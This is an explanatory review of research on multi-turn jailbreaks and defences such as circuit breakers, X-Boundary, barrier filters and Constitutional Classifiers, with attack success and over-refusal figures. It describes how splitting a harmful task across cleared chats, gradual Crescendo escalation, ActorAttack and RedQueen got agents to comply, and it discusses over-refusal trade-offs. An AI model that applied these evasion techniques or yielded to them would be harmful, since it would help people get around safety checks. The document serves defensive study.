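More recently, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested seven agents that operate software on 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with business records. They gave the agents each task both whole and split into an average of six parts, clearing the conversation history after each part. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when given them in parts. These six fully completed 42.7% to 68.3% of the split tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones.

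Kothamasu and colleagues counted a task as refused if the agent declined any one of its parts, so the refusal rate for each part was even lower. If a task has six parts and the agent refuses each independently, a rate of 16.6% per task corresponds to about 3% per part. Three separate safety classifiers, given each part alone, also flagged only about 3% of the parts.

Most of the seventh agent's gain seems to have come from splitting making the tasks easier. This agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 23.8% of the whole tasks and completed 15.7%, about one in five of those it attempted. After splitting, it refused 1.8% and completed 32.0%, about one in three of those it attempted. If it had still completed only one in five, fewer refusals would have raised its success rate to only about 20%. Easier tasks may also have helped the other six agents, but they can't fully explain those results, because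 even if those agents had completed every whole task they didn't refuse, none would have succeeded more than 11.7% of the time.

Changes to files and databases remained between parts, so the agents did not start each part entirely afresh. A later instruction could refer to a file without saying what was in it, much as a chat user can say "put that in one sentence". Some parts may therefore have looked harmless only because the harmful detail was elsewhere. The experiment combines both ways of making the request smaller, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reading an earlier file could also change how an agent judges a task, which makes this a less clean test than separate chats without tools.

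### Do better models make splitting more effective?

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable models give more useful answers to parts of a harmful request. One model, with its refusals removed, split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions, much as a robotics project, the paper's harmless example, can be divided into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The same model later combined the answers, so only the model answering the questions varied. Four judge models compared the combined results in pairs. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to give more useful answers.

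GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the neutral questions outright and 19.2% in part, the highest partial-refusal rate of the eight models. Its answers still did well in the comparisons, because a partial refusal can contain the fragment the user needs. DeepSeek refused 11.1% outright, and the judges rated its combined results as less useful. These comparisons only rank the models against one another, so they don't show how much any of them added to what the combining model could have written on its own.

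Liao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the effect. Let R be the probability that the combined answers produce a forbidden result, and R* the same probability if the answers came from an ideal model that had learned its training data perfectly. Let Δ measure how far the real model's answers are, on average, from the ideal model's. For k questions,

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

As a model improves, Δ shrinks and R must move closer to R*. A better model can reproduce the necessary pieces more faithfully if its training data contained them. If the data never contained them, R* is close to zero and improvement doesn't create this danger.

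The formula doesn't predict how large the risk is for real models. With five questions, it gives no information once Δ reaches 0.4, because the right-hand side is then 1 and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Δ could easily exceed 0.4 for long answers, since it adds up over all the tokens in an answer.

### When is it wrong to supply the last piece?

If every piece is public and harmless, a model may not be doing anything wrong by supplying the last one. According to the counterfactual argument, the user could have looked it up, so a refusal prevents nothing and fails people who ask for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives this argument some weight. It lists the free availability of information among the factors that bear on a possible harm, along with the harm's probability and severity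 and whether the model is its direct cause.

The argument is about whether an answer is available elsewhere, not how much it reveals. In the film example, the last answer reveals more than the other three together and completes the solution. It still makes little difference if the visitor could have read it in a review, but it makes most of the difference if they could not have found it elsewhere.

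One reply to the counterfactual argument is that a model can help by assembling public information into a more useful form. Public facts are mixed with errors and irrelevant details, and someone has to know which ones matter and how they fit together. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that public textbooks gave a weaker model little or no gain in a hazardous field, while a stronger model's harmless answers closed about 39% of the gap between the two models.

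The strength of this reply depends on who puts the pieces together. In the experiments with split tasks, another model chose the parts, and the model under test supplied knowledge or work without seeing the plan. But if a visitor lists the four innocent suspects and asks the film chatbot who that leaves, the chatbot is putting the pieces together itself. It should treat the question as a direct request for the murderer's name.

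The decision is harder when the last piece is one more ordinary fact. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 users send the same message. If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so the model can reasonably tell them what to avoid.

The group of users to consider when judging a request depends on how much of the conversation the model has access to. Suppose 1,000 people ask the film chatbot whether the gardener is innocent, and ten of them are trying to work out the ending. If the chatbot has only that message, the chance that a given user is trying to work out the ending is 1%. But suppose only 20 of the 1,000 have already asked about the other suspects, including all ten who want the ending. Among those 20, the chance is 50%. A chatbot with access to the earlier questions therefore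 has a reason to refuse these users that it would not have with someone who asked only about the gardener.

A cinema chain might accept even those odds, because a spoiler does little damage. For a severe harm, a much smaller share of ill-intentioned users would justify a refusal, especially if the answer saved them work they couldn't easily do themselves. But when the user has spread the questions over separate chats, the model can't pick out the 20 and could stop them only by refusing all 1,000. Anthropic treats a model as less responsible for harm that someone deceived it into causing. Most of the blame then belongs to the person who divided the task, though a company that can link the chats may still recognise the series.

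## Which defences keep the model's own standard fixed?

When a user splits a task over separate chats, a model can end up helping with all of it without its standard changing. In the other slopes, the line between what the model grants and what it refuses moves during the conversation, so a defence can work by keeping that line fixed. In the toy model, where the limit after each grant is 3 + k × (severity just granted), this means bringing k close to zero.

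A defence can also lower the attack success rate without changing k. Suppose k is 0.8 and training lowers the starting limit from 3 to 1.5. The limit then approaches 1.5/(1 − 0.8) = 7.5 instead of 15, and the user never obtains the most severe item on the scale. But earlier answers influence the model as strongly as before, and it now refuses cold requests of severity 2 that it used to grant. Reducing k to 0.5 while keeping the starting limit at 3 holds the limit to 6 without affecting cold requests. To distinguish the two effects, researchers have to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, as well as the attack success rate.

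### Interrupting a harmful answer

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model how to reply to harmful requests. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to disrupt their own internal states when they start producing a harmful answer. In principle, this protects against attitude change, because a harmful answer should still trigger the circuit breaker even if the conversation has made the request look harmless.

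The training uses two sets of texts. One contains harmful answers. The other contains ordinary conversations, harmless prompts that look alarming and, for Llama-3, proper refusals. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the model and train a second copy. If h is the frozen copy's internal state for a piece of text and h′ is the trained copy's, the training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

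rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), for harmful answers

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖, for everything else

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If h is (3, 4) and h′ is (4, −3), there is no penalty, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0 and the cosine is therefore zero. The rerouting loss thus pushes the trained copy's state for a harmful answer away from the state that would normally produce it. The retain loss keeps the state for other text unchanged. Only the rerouting loss counts at the start of training, but the two losses have equal weight by the end.

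Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the harmful requests from the first set and keep only the answers. The circuit breaker then has to work after something has got past the model's refusals. A model whose state has been disrupted may not refuse politely. In one direct test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the hardened Llama-3-8B produced a long run of repeated words and stray symbols.

Across nine kinds of attack and plain requests, the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. Over-refusal on real user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral 7B.

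Zou and colleagues say they focused on single-turn conversations, and automated Crescendo attacks later succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened Llama model. A circuit breaker reacts to internal states like those its training texts produced. The probe experiments suggest that a Crescendo conversation makes the states for a harmful answer resemble those for harmless text, so the circuit breaker may not react. Zou and colleagues' own tests support this explanation, because when they trained on one category of harm and tested on another, the protection depended on how similar the two were.

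### Adding conversations to the training data

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the gap comes from the training data. They gave Qwen2.5-7B circuit-breaker training with single-turn examples only, then with harmful answers from multi-turn attacks added, and then with two further changes meant to reduce over-refusal. They tested each version against Crescendo, ActorAttack and RedQueen. ActorAttack approaches its goal through related people and things, and in RedQueen the user claims to be trying to prevent harm. All figures below are percentages, and the last column averages four over-refusal benchmarks.

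| Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 8.2 |
| Single-turn examples | 63.0 | 11.5 | 30.0 | 12.4 |
| With multi-turn examples added | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 31.0 |
| With harmless borderline examples added | 15.5 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| With a separation loss added | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |

The single-turn examples halved Crescendo's success rate, so some of the protection carried over to conversations, but they did little against ActorAttack. Adding multi-turn examples closed most of the gap but made the model refuse nearly a third of the harmless prompts.

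Lu, Liu and colleagues trace the extra refusals to borderline questions, such as one about a drug's effects on health. The model's internal states for these questions lie close to its states for harmful text, so training that disrupts one also disrupts the other. Their method, X-Boundary, adds a third penalty to the two that circuit breakers use:

separation loss = max(0, cos(r, b)).

Here r is the trained model's state for a refusal and b is the original model's state for a harmless answer to a borderline question. The formula uses refusals because the rest of the training moves most harmful states towards them, so pushing refusals away from borderline answers also pushes those harmful states away.

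X-Boundary's benefit was largest on Qwen2.5-14B. Circuit breakers trained with conversations cut Crescendo's success rate from 36% to 8% but raised average over-refusal from 4.8% to 47.8%. With X-Boundary, the success rate was 12% and over-refusal was 7.8%. The paper's headline reduction in over-refusal, about 20 percentage points, is relative to circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B. X-Boundary raised over-refusal from 9.4% in the untreated Llama model to 14.8%.

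The last row of the table looks like a fall in the toy model's k, because the attacks succeed much less often while the model answers harmless cold requests almost as often as before. There are two reasons for caution. First, *TRACE* (2026), which tries to get multi-turn protection from single-turn examples alone, notes that the conversations used for X-Boundary come from a collection released by ActorAttack's creators. The model may have learned to recognise that attack, although this doesn't explain the results for the other two. Second, a model trained on conversations that turn harmful might become suspicious late in any long conversation on a sensitive subject, and the over-refusal benchmarks would not detect this because they consist of single prompts.

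Circuit breakers also did badly on a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. They reduced ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary reduced it to 34.0%. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) extends conversation training to small models that read images as well as text. On an independent benchmark, it reports that a combined safety index rose from 0.50 to 0.81 and that replies became more helpful.

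### A safety barrier

Engineers who design robots often try to define a set of safe states from which nothing can push the machine out. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, applied this idea to conversations. A small neural network keeps a running summary x of the conversation and updates it with each user message u:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ).

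A second network predicts how a judge would rate the chat model's reply, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). It turns this prediction into a danger score:

h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) = P(unsafe) − P(most likely safe rating).

The filter blocks the message if h + η ≥ 0, where h is the danger score and η is a safety margin. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 45% to an unsafe reply, 35% to a rating of 1, and 20% to the other safe ratings combined. The danger score is then 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10, so the filter blocks the message.

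The barrier function is the worst case of this score:

φ(x) = max h(x, u) + η, over all messages u that the user might plausibly send next.

If φ is negative, no plausible next message should get a harmful reply. Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if φ is negative now and will remain negative after any plausible next message. But nobody can list every plausible message, so in practice the filter checks only the message that arrives, and the training assumes that messages from known attacks are the worst possible. The guarantee therefore depends on that assumption and on how well the small networks imitate a real conversation.

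Hu and colleagues' method puts a separate filter in front of the chat model and leaves the model itself unchanged, although they call the method steering. The filter's summary draws only on the user's messages, so the chat model's earlier answers can't set a precedent for the filter.

With η = 0.001, the filter cut Crescendo's success rate from 56.5% to 26.0% on GPT-4o and from 21.5% to 12.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 60.0% to 3.5% on GPT-4o and from 20.0% to 4.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look alarming, over-refusal rose by only 2.2 percentage points on each model.

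A general knowledge exam revealed a much larger cost. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 66.0% to 46.7%, and the score of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, fell from 78.5% to 56.1%. If a blocked question counts as a wrong answer and the filter blocks easy and hard questions equally often, both results imply that it blocked about 29% of the exam:

1 − 46.7/66.0 ≈ 1 − 56.1/78.5 ≈ 0.29.

With η = 0, the same calculation gives about 2%, but Crescendo's success rate on Llama-3-8B was then 36.0%, compared with 18.0% with the larger margin and 45.0% without the filter. An example from Hu and colleagues shows why such a small margin matters. In a conversation about heist films, the last message asked for a plan and had a danger score of 0.0002. The third message, an ordinary question about the films, scored −0.0010, so a margin of 0.001 puts it right at the limit too.

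### Keeping the assistant in character

The methods described so far target harmful text or harmful requests. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues proposed targeting the persona from which a model answers, by setting a floor on its Assistant Axis score. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the scores recorded across all roles, which is close to the model's average score when it acts as an ordinary assistant. They applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

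The persona prompts in their test obtained harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. The floor's reduction of nearly 60% would still leave a rate of about 26% to 35%. The floor removes a large part of the persona's effect but doesn't restore the standard the model applies when there is no persona.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues name slow escalation over a long conversation as one of three common sources of persona drift, but they tested the floor on conversations only in individual case studies. They also didn't measure the floor's effect on harmless prompts that look alarming. When they instead pushed the models towards the assistant end of the axis, refusals increased slightly in some models, but the models mostly still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer.

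Applying a constant push to a model's internal states affects harmless conversations as well as harmful ones. *BarrierSteer* (2026) therefore learns a curved boundary between safe and unsafe states, and lets operators choose how strongly to correct a state that crosses it. At high strength, the success rate of a standard set of attacks fell to zero. The paper recommends lower strength where ordinary usefulness matters more.

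### Stopping after having helped

A different kind of training addresses precedent and pattern continuation. If a model's safety examples all consist of one request and one refusal, they don't show it how to stop after helping several times. Developers can add conversations in which the model helps with the early requests and declines a later one, to teach it that its earlier help is no reason to continue.

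Lu, Liu and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 1,680 safe conversations. Crescendo's success rate fell from 34% to 8%, but average over-refusal rose from 9.4% to 37.2%. Training on pairs of better and worse replies gave a success rate of 14% and over-refusal of 26.7%. Because the models refused so many harmless prompts, much of the improvement could come from a lower starting limit rather than a smaller k. Lu, Liu and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate is unreliable when over-refusal is high. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised one attack's success rate on Phi-4 from 33.0% to 46.5%, which they attribute to the harmless examples in the training data.

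An easier method is to put examples of refusals in the context, as Zeming Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. It relies on the model's tendency to continue a pattern, which many-shot attacks also exploit, so it works poorly when examples of compliance greatly outnumber the refusals. Jordan also found that an unrelated refusal in the context made two Claude Opus models more compliant, which is another reason to doubt the method.

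Reasoning before answering lets a model check a request against something other than its last reply. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, trains a model to recall written safety rules and work out how they apply. The film chatbot would then check whether an answer gives away the ending, instead of whether it resembles the previous answer. The Gemma-2-9B results described earlier are encouraging because training on examples with safety reasoning reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal.

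Models that reason before answering can still be persuaded, though. All three models that Meincke and colleagues tested did so, and persuasive prompts still raised their compliance by 16 points on average. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls deliberative alignment helpful but not a complete solution, because a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

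*ShallowDefend* (2026) found in tests that having the model deliberate provided little of the protection unless the model also committed to a decision. A written decision may help because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. If so, the defence keeps the model to its refusal through the influence of earlier text, which attackers usually exploit. The tests replayed scripted attacks, so they don't show what happens when an attacker adapts to the defence.

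The same paper criticises training methods that reward a model according to a judge's score. The model then learns the judge's mistakes, and a later evaluation with a similar judge won't reveal them. This is a serious problem if judges are as unreliable on disputed answers as the comparison with human labels suggested.

### Rules and standards

None of these methods determines what the model's standard should be, and if the standard is vague, a user can still press on the borderline cases. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. A rule settles cases in advance, while a standard leaves the decision to whoever applies it. "Don't spoil the film" is a standard, and a rule with the same purpose would be "discuss nothing after the eightieth minute".

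A rule holds firm against small steps but can give the wrong answer in cases its authors didn't foresee. In 1927, the US Supreme Court held that a driver who can't tell whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later, the Court heard the case of a driver for whom getting out would have been useless and possibly dangerous. It limited the earlier rule and let a jury decide whether he had been reasonably careful.

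OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, which combine rules and standards in different proportions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers can override its defaults, some more easily than others, but not its hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. A model may infer from the conversation that a user wants a different tone or style, but it needs an explicit instruction to change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, which OpenAI writes "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

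In the toy model's terms, OpenAI wants k to be above zero for style and zero for truthfulness and the hard rules. A user's argument, however persuasive, has only the user's authority, so it makes no difference to a hard rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date the latest revision to 18 August 2026 and list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the model's capabilities, among other things, but none to this ranking.

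Anthropic relies more on judgement. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rules the company might have written, and it explains its reasons in the hope that Claude will agree with them. The exceptions are a few hard constraints on extreme harms, which Anthropic wants Claude to keep even when an argument for crossing one seems compelling. Claude may admit that the argument is interesting and still decline. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated.

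Under both approaches, neither a good argument nor a long conversation should change how the model handles the most severe requests. The approaches differ more on less severe requests. OpenAI specifies which defaults may change and what it takes to change them. Anthropic mostly asks Claude to weigh the circumstances, including the conversation so far. That lets Claude respond sensibly to new information, but it also gives a user more opportunity to influence the decision.

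An absolute rule against the most severe requests does not stop the model's limit from rising below that point. Suppose the toy model has k = 0.8 and an absolute rule against anything above severity 9. The limit rises from 3 to 5.4, 7.3 and 8.9 as before, and stops at 9. The rule prevents the worst outcome, but the user still obtains many things the model would have refused at the start. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* makes a related criticism, that Anthropic's hard constraints are so extreme that they leave it unclear how Claude is expected to behave in several edge cases.

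Anthropic applies its hard constraints only to flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing the prohibited thing. Claude uses judgement in less clear cases, so it doesn't have to refuse a chemistry student because of a rule about weapons. But Claude must also judge whether a case is flagrant, so a gradual conversation could still prevent the constraint from applying by making a flagrant request look uncertain.

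OpenAI's hard rules have a similar weakness. They cover behaviour that "could contribute to catastrophic risks", and people can disagree about what contributes. Even a rule that nothing outweighs can be inexact. An exact rule, like the cinema chain's eighty-minute rule, is much harder to write for dangerous knowledge than for films.

A written line also has no effect until training has taught the model to follow it. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany complains that Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives little detail about its role in training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every context. Training could easily miss long conversations that approach a line slowly.

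## Which defences judge the conversation as a whole, and what do they cost?

Training can miss long conversations that move slowly toward something the model should refuse, so companies also put safeguards around the model. These are usually separate classifiers that read the user's messages, the model's answers or both, and can block a reply. A classifier didn't write the earlier answers, so it has no need to stay consistent with them. But if it is itself a language model that reads the whole conversation, the earlier turns may still affect how it judges the last one.

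A filter's observation scope, meaning how much it reads together, limits what it can catch. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels: a single turn, one whole conversation, and several conversations that the company has linked. Gradual escalation becomes detectable when the filter reads a whole conversation, but a task split across separate chats becomes detectable only when it reads the linked conversations together.

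### A sum that no single message reveals

Suppose the cinema chain adds a filter that scores each message from 0 to 10 for how directly it asks about the ending. The filter blocks any message that scores above 5. One visitor sends six messages with the scores below.

| Message | Score | Running total | Fading total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6.4 |
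| 5 | 3 | 11 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 15 | 10.5 |

The filter blocks none of them. If it added up the scores and stepped in when the total passed 10, it would act at the fifth message. But it would also act at the eleventh message from a fan whose messages each score 1.

The last column avoids this by multiplying the old total by 0.8 before adding each new score. The fan's total then never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, while the visitor's passes 10 at the sixth message. However, the filter acts later, and it never acts against someone whose scores stay at 2 or below.

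Another defence checks the combined output. Before the chatbot sends a reply, a second model reads it together with all the earlier replies and tries to identify the murderer. If the chatbot has cleared three of the five suspects, the second model can only guess between the remaining two. A reply that clears a fourth would reveal the murderer, so the filter withholds it, even if the question sounded innocent. This check is easy to define because the film has one known secret. For a dangerous subject, someone has to decide in advance which combinations of answers would be harmful.

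Neither method has to wait until the conversation ends. Li and colleagues suggest that a monitor update its assessment after every turn and trigger closer review once the evidence passes a threshold. They add that tests should measure how early and how steadily it does so, as well as whether its final assessment is correct.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. They had a language model write questions and answers for each category, then added variety by translating, rewording and disguising them. They trained two classifiers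 on these examples. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it can cut the answer off midway.

The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on nearly every forbidden question in a field. They focused on these because a dangerous project has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer this kind of calculation only as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult.

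In one test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, using methods that included gradual escalation. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

An improved version let through 4.4% of a large set of artificial attacks, compared with 86% for the model without classifiers. It increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public challenge that followed. The filters held for five days, and then four participants got past them on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

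Separate filters for questions and answers can miss harm that shows only when the two are read together. "The fourth one" is a harmless reply by itself, but not if the visitor has just listed the suspects and asked which of them did it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question and the conversation before it. Filtering took 50% more compute because a larger model had to read every answer.

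They made up for the extra computation by checking in two stages. In the final version, a probe uses internal states that Claude computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to make its decision. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

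The table compares the four systems. A "serious weakness" means an attack method that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
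| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, reports that the last system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. The saving is large and easy to measure, but the ranking for robustness is less certain. Testers found one weakness in the last system in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the two-stage system without the probe, they would have found 1.7 on average, which is too small a difference to show that the probe made the system stronger. The evidence for reading questions and answers together is stronger. The three newer systems had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for separate filters, although the test questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

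Experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacked the probe. The figures also pool every kind of attack, so they don't measure how well an exchange classifier handles gradual conversations.

### When more context makes detection worse

A filter can read a whole conversation and still combine the turns badly. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues tested this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) with GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's text with an agreeable opening to a reply, such as "Sure", and computes a gradient, which shows how the model's weights would need to change to make that opening more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to give gradients that point in similar directions, so GradSafe scores a prompt by the cosine between its gradient and the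 average gradient for known unsafe prompts.

To apply this to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored every run of one, two, three or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they tested how well these scores separated 537 human-written attacks from harmless conversations. With runs of three messages, the AUROC was 98% when another model had written the harmless conversations, but only 76% with 2,000 real ones. A threshold that flagged 9% of the artificial harmless conversations flagged 91% of the real ones, so a company that tuned the detector on artificial chats would block most harmless conversations.

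Reading more messages together made the results worse, with AUROC falling from 81% for single messages to 76% for runs of three and 74% for the full history. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution. Suppose the one revealing message has the gradient (1, 0), which matches the unsafe direction exactly and gives a cosine of 1. If two harmless messages each have the gradient (0, 1) and the gradients are added, the total is (1, 2) and the cosine falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45.

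The pattern didn't hold on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Every version scored between 55% and 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the full history scored highest.

Gradual attacks were even harder to detect. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations with the Llama model, the AUROC was 50% for single messages and 31% for runs of three. A figure below 50% means that the detector usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. The detector reads only the user's messages, before the model replies, so it can act before the model writes anything harmful or starts an irreversible action with a software tool, but it can't use evidence in the replies.

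In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found that judging the whole conversation doesn't guarantee better protection than judging each turn alone. They ran five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, with and without various defences. The average success rate was 58.3% without a defence. The best filter that judges each turn alone reduced it to 40.4%, while two detectors that track risk across the conversation reduced it only to 50.2% and 54.2%.

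The first of those two detectors was the barrier filter by Hu, Robey and Liu. It cut Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o by more than half in its developers' tests, but only from 81.8% to 75.5% here. The two studies ran the attack differently, and a detector trained on one version may not recognise another. The turn filter may also simply have been a better classifier. A conversation-level detector has an advantage only if it is about as good at recognising harm as a turn filter.

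### Misleading the attacker's judge

D-Judge, Gong and colleagues' own defence, makes the scores that guide many automated attacks misleading, rather than trying to detect the attacks. These attacks use a judge model to score each reply for how close it comes to the harmful goal. The attacking program uses the score to revise its next message, and usually stops when the score reaches the maximum.

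This defence places a small rewriting model between the chat model and the user. The rewriter rewords each reply so that a judge will rate it as more harmful, without changing its meaning. A separate check tests whether the original and the rewrite each imply the other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times. The higher ratings lead the attacking program to keep adjusting its messages towards something that only looks like progress, or to stop early because it appears to have succeeded.

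D-Judge reduced the average success rate of the five attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. Gong and colleagues scored the chat model's original replies, so the rewriting did not distort their measurement. Part of the reduction came from attacks that stopped too soon. For the most resistant attack, the success rate fell from 73.0% to 17.0%, but only to 30.8% when the attacking program continued after a maximum score.

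The protection was also weaker when the attacker used a newer judge. In a separate test with the same attack, the attack's success rate fell from 51.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4.

All users, including honest ones, receive rewritten replies. On a general test of conversation, average scores fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. That test also uses a model as its judge, so the rewriting may have lowered the scores without making the replies less useful. Scores on a test of following exact instructions barely fell. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in ordinary chats, which adds about 2.4 seconds to a 300-token reply.

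D-Judge doesn't withhold anything, so if the film chatbot names the murderer, the rewritten reply does too. It defends against automated search, but does little against boundary erosion by a person who reads the replies and decides what to ask next. Gong and colleagues say it is also unlikely to work against attacks prepared in advance on another model.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it flags 0.95 attacks on average and 99.99 honest conversations. The share of flags that are right is

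0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.94%,

or about 1 in 106. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 honest conversation in 10,500. The single-message version of GradSafe caught 51% of the human attacks when it wrongly flagged 10% of real conversations. At the same frequency of attacks, about 1 of its flags in 2,000 would be right.

Checking every turn adds to the problem, because a long honest conversation gives the filter many chances to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly stops 0.05% of exchanges and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 0.6% of honest twelve-turn conversations.

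A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations, independently of the first check, about 47% of the conversations that both flag are attacks. A third such check would raise the share to 99%, but all three would flag only 86% of attacks. Real checks are not fully independent, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. This may be why the combination worked better than either alone.

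A company should therefore base its response to a flag on how reliable the flag is. If 1 flag in 106 is right, a flag can justify a second look but not a refusal, and certainly not closing someone's account.

### Linking conversations to an account

A company can also look for repeated flags on one account. Anthropic suggested this after its public challenge, as a way to find people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and to fix any weaknesses they discover. OpenAI says it improved how GPT-6 Astra's safeguards handle context from several conversations, and that it is stricter with accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI also trained the model itself to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk.

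Account-level monitoring can catch a task that someone has split across chats, if the chats are all with the same company. It can also make flags more reliable. If 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker and the detector has the same error rates as before, there is a 99% chance that a user whose last three conversations were all flagged is an attacker.

This calculation assumes that false flags fall on honest users at random, which is unlikely because a chemistry teacher, for example, asks about chemistry every week. Suppose the same 1% of honest users set off the detector every time and the others never do. Then only about 1 in 118 users with three flags is an attacker, and the repeated flags add no evidence. Those honest users would also get stricter treatment in every later chat, not just one mistaken refusal.

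A company has to keep more data as the observation scope widens. A turn filter can discard each message after scoring it, and a conversation filter uses text that the chat model has to read anyway. Linking conversations requires the company to store something about each user between chats, even if the user has turned off memory features. Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 have to allow 30 days of data retention, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's review of the model's documentation. Keeping only a risk score would reveal less about a user's illnesses, debts or politics than keeping the text. But if the company deletes the text, neither its staff nor the user can check whether the score was fair.

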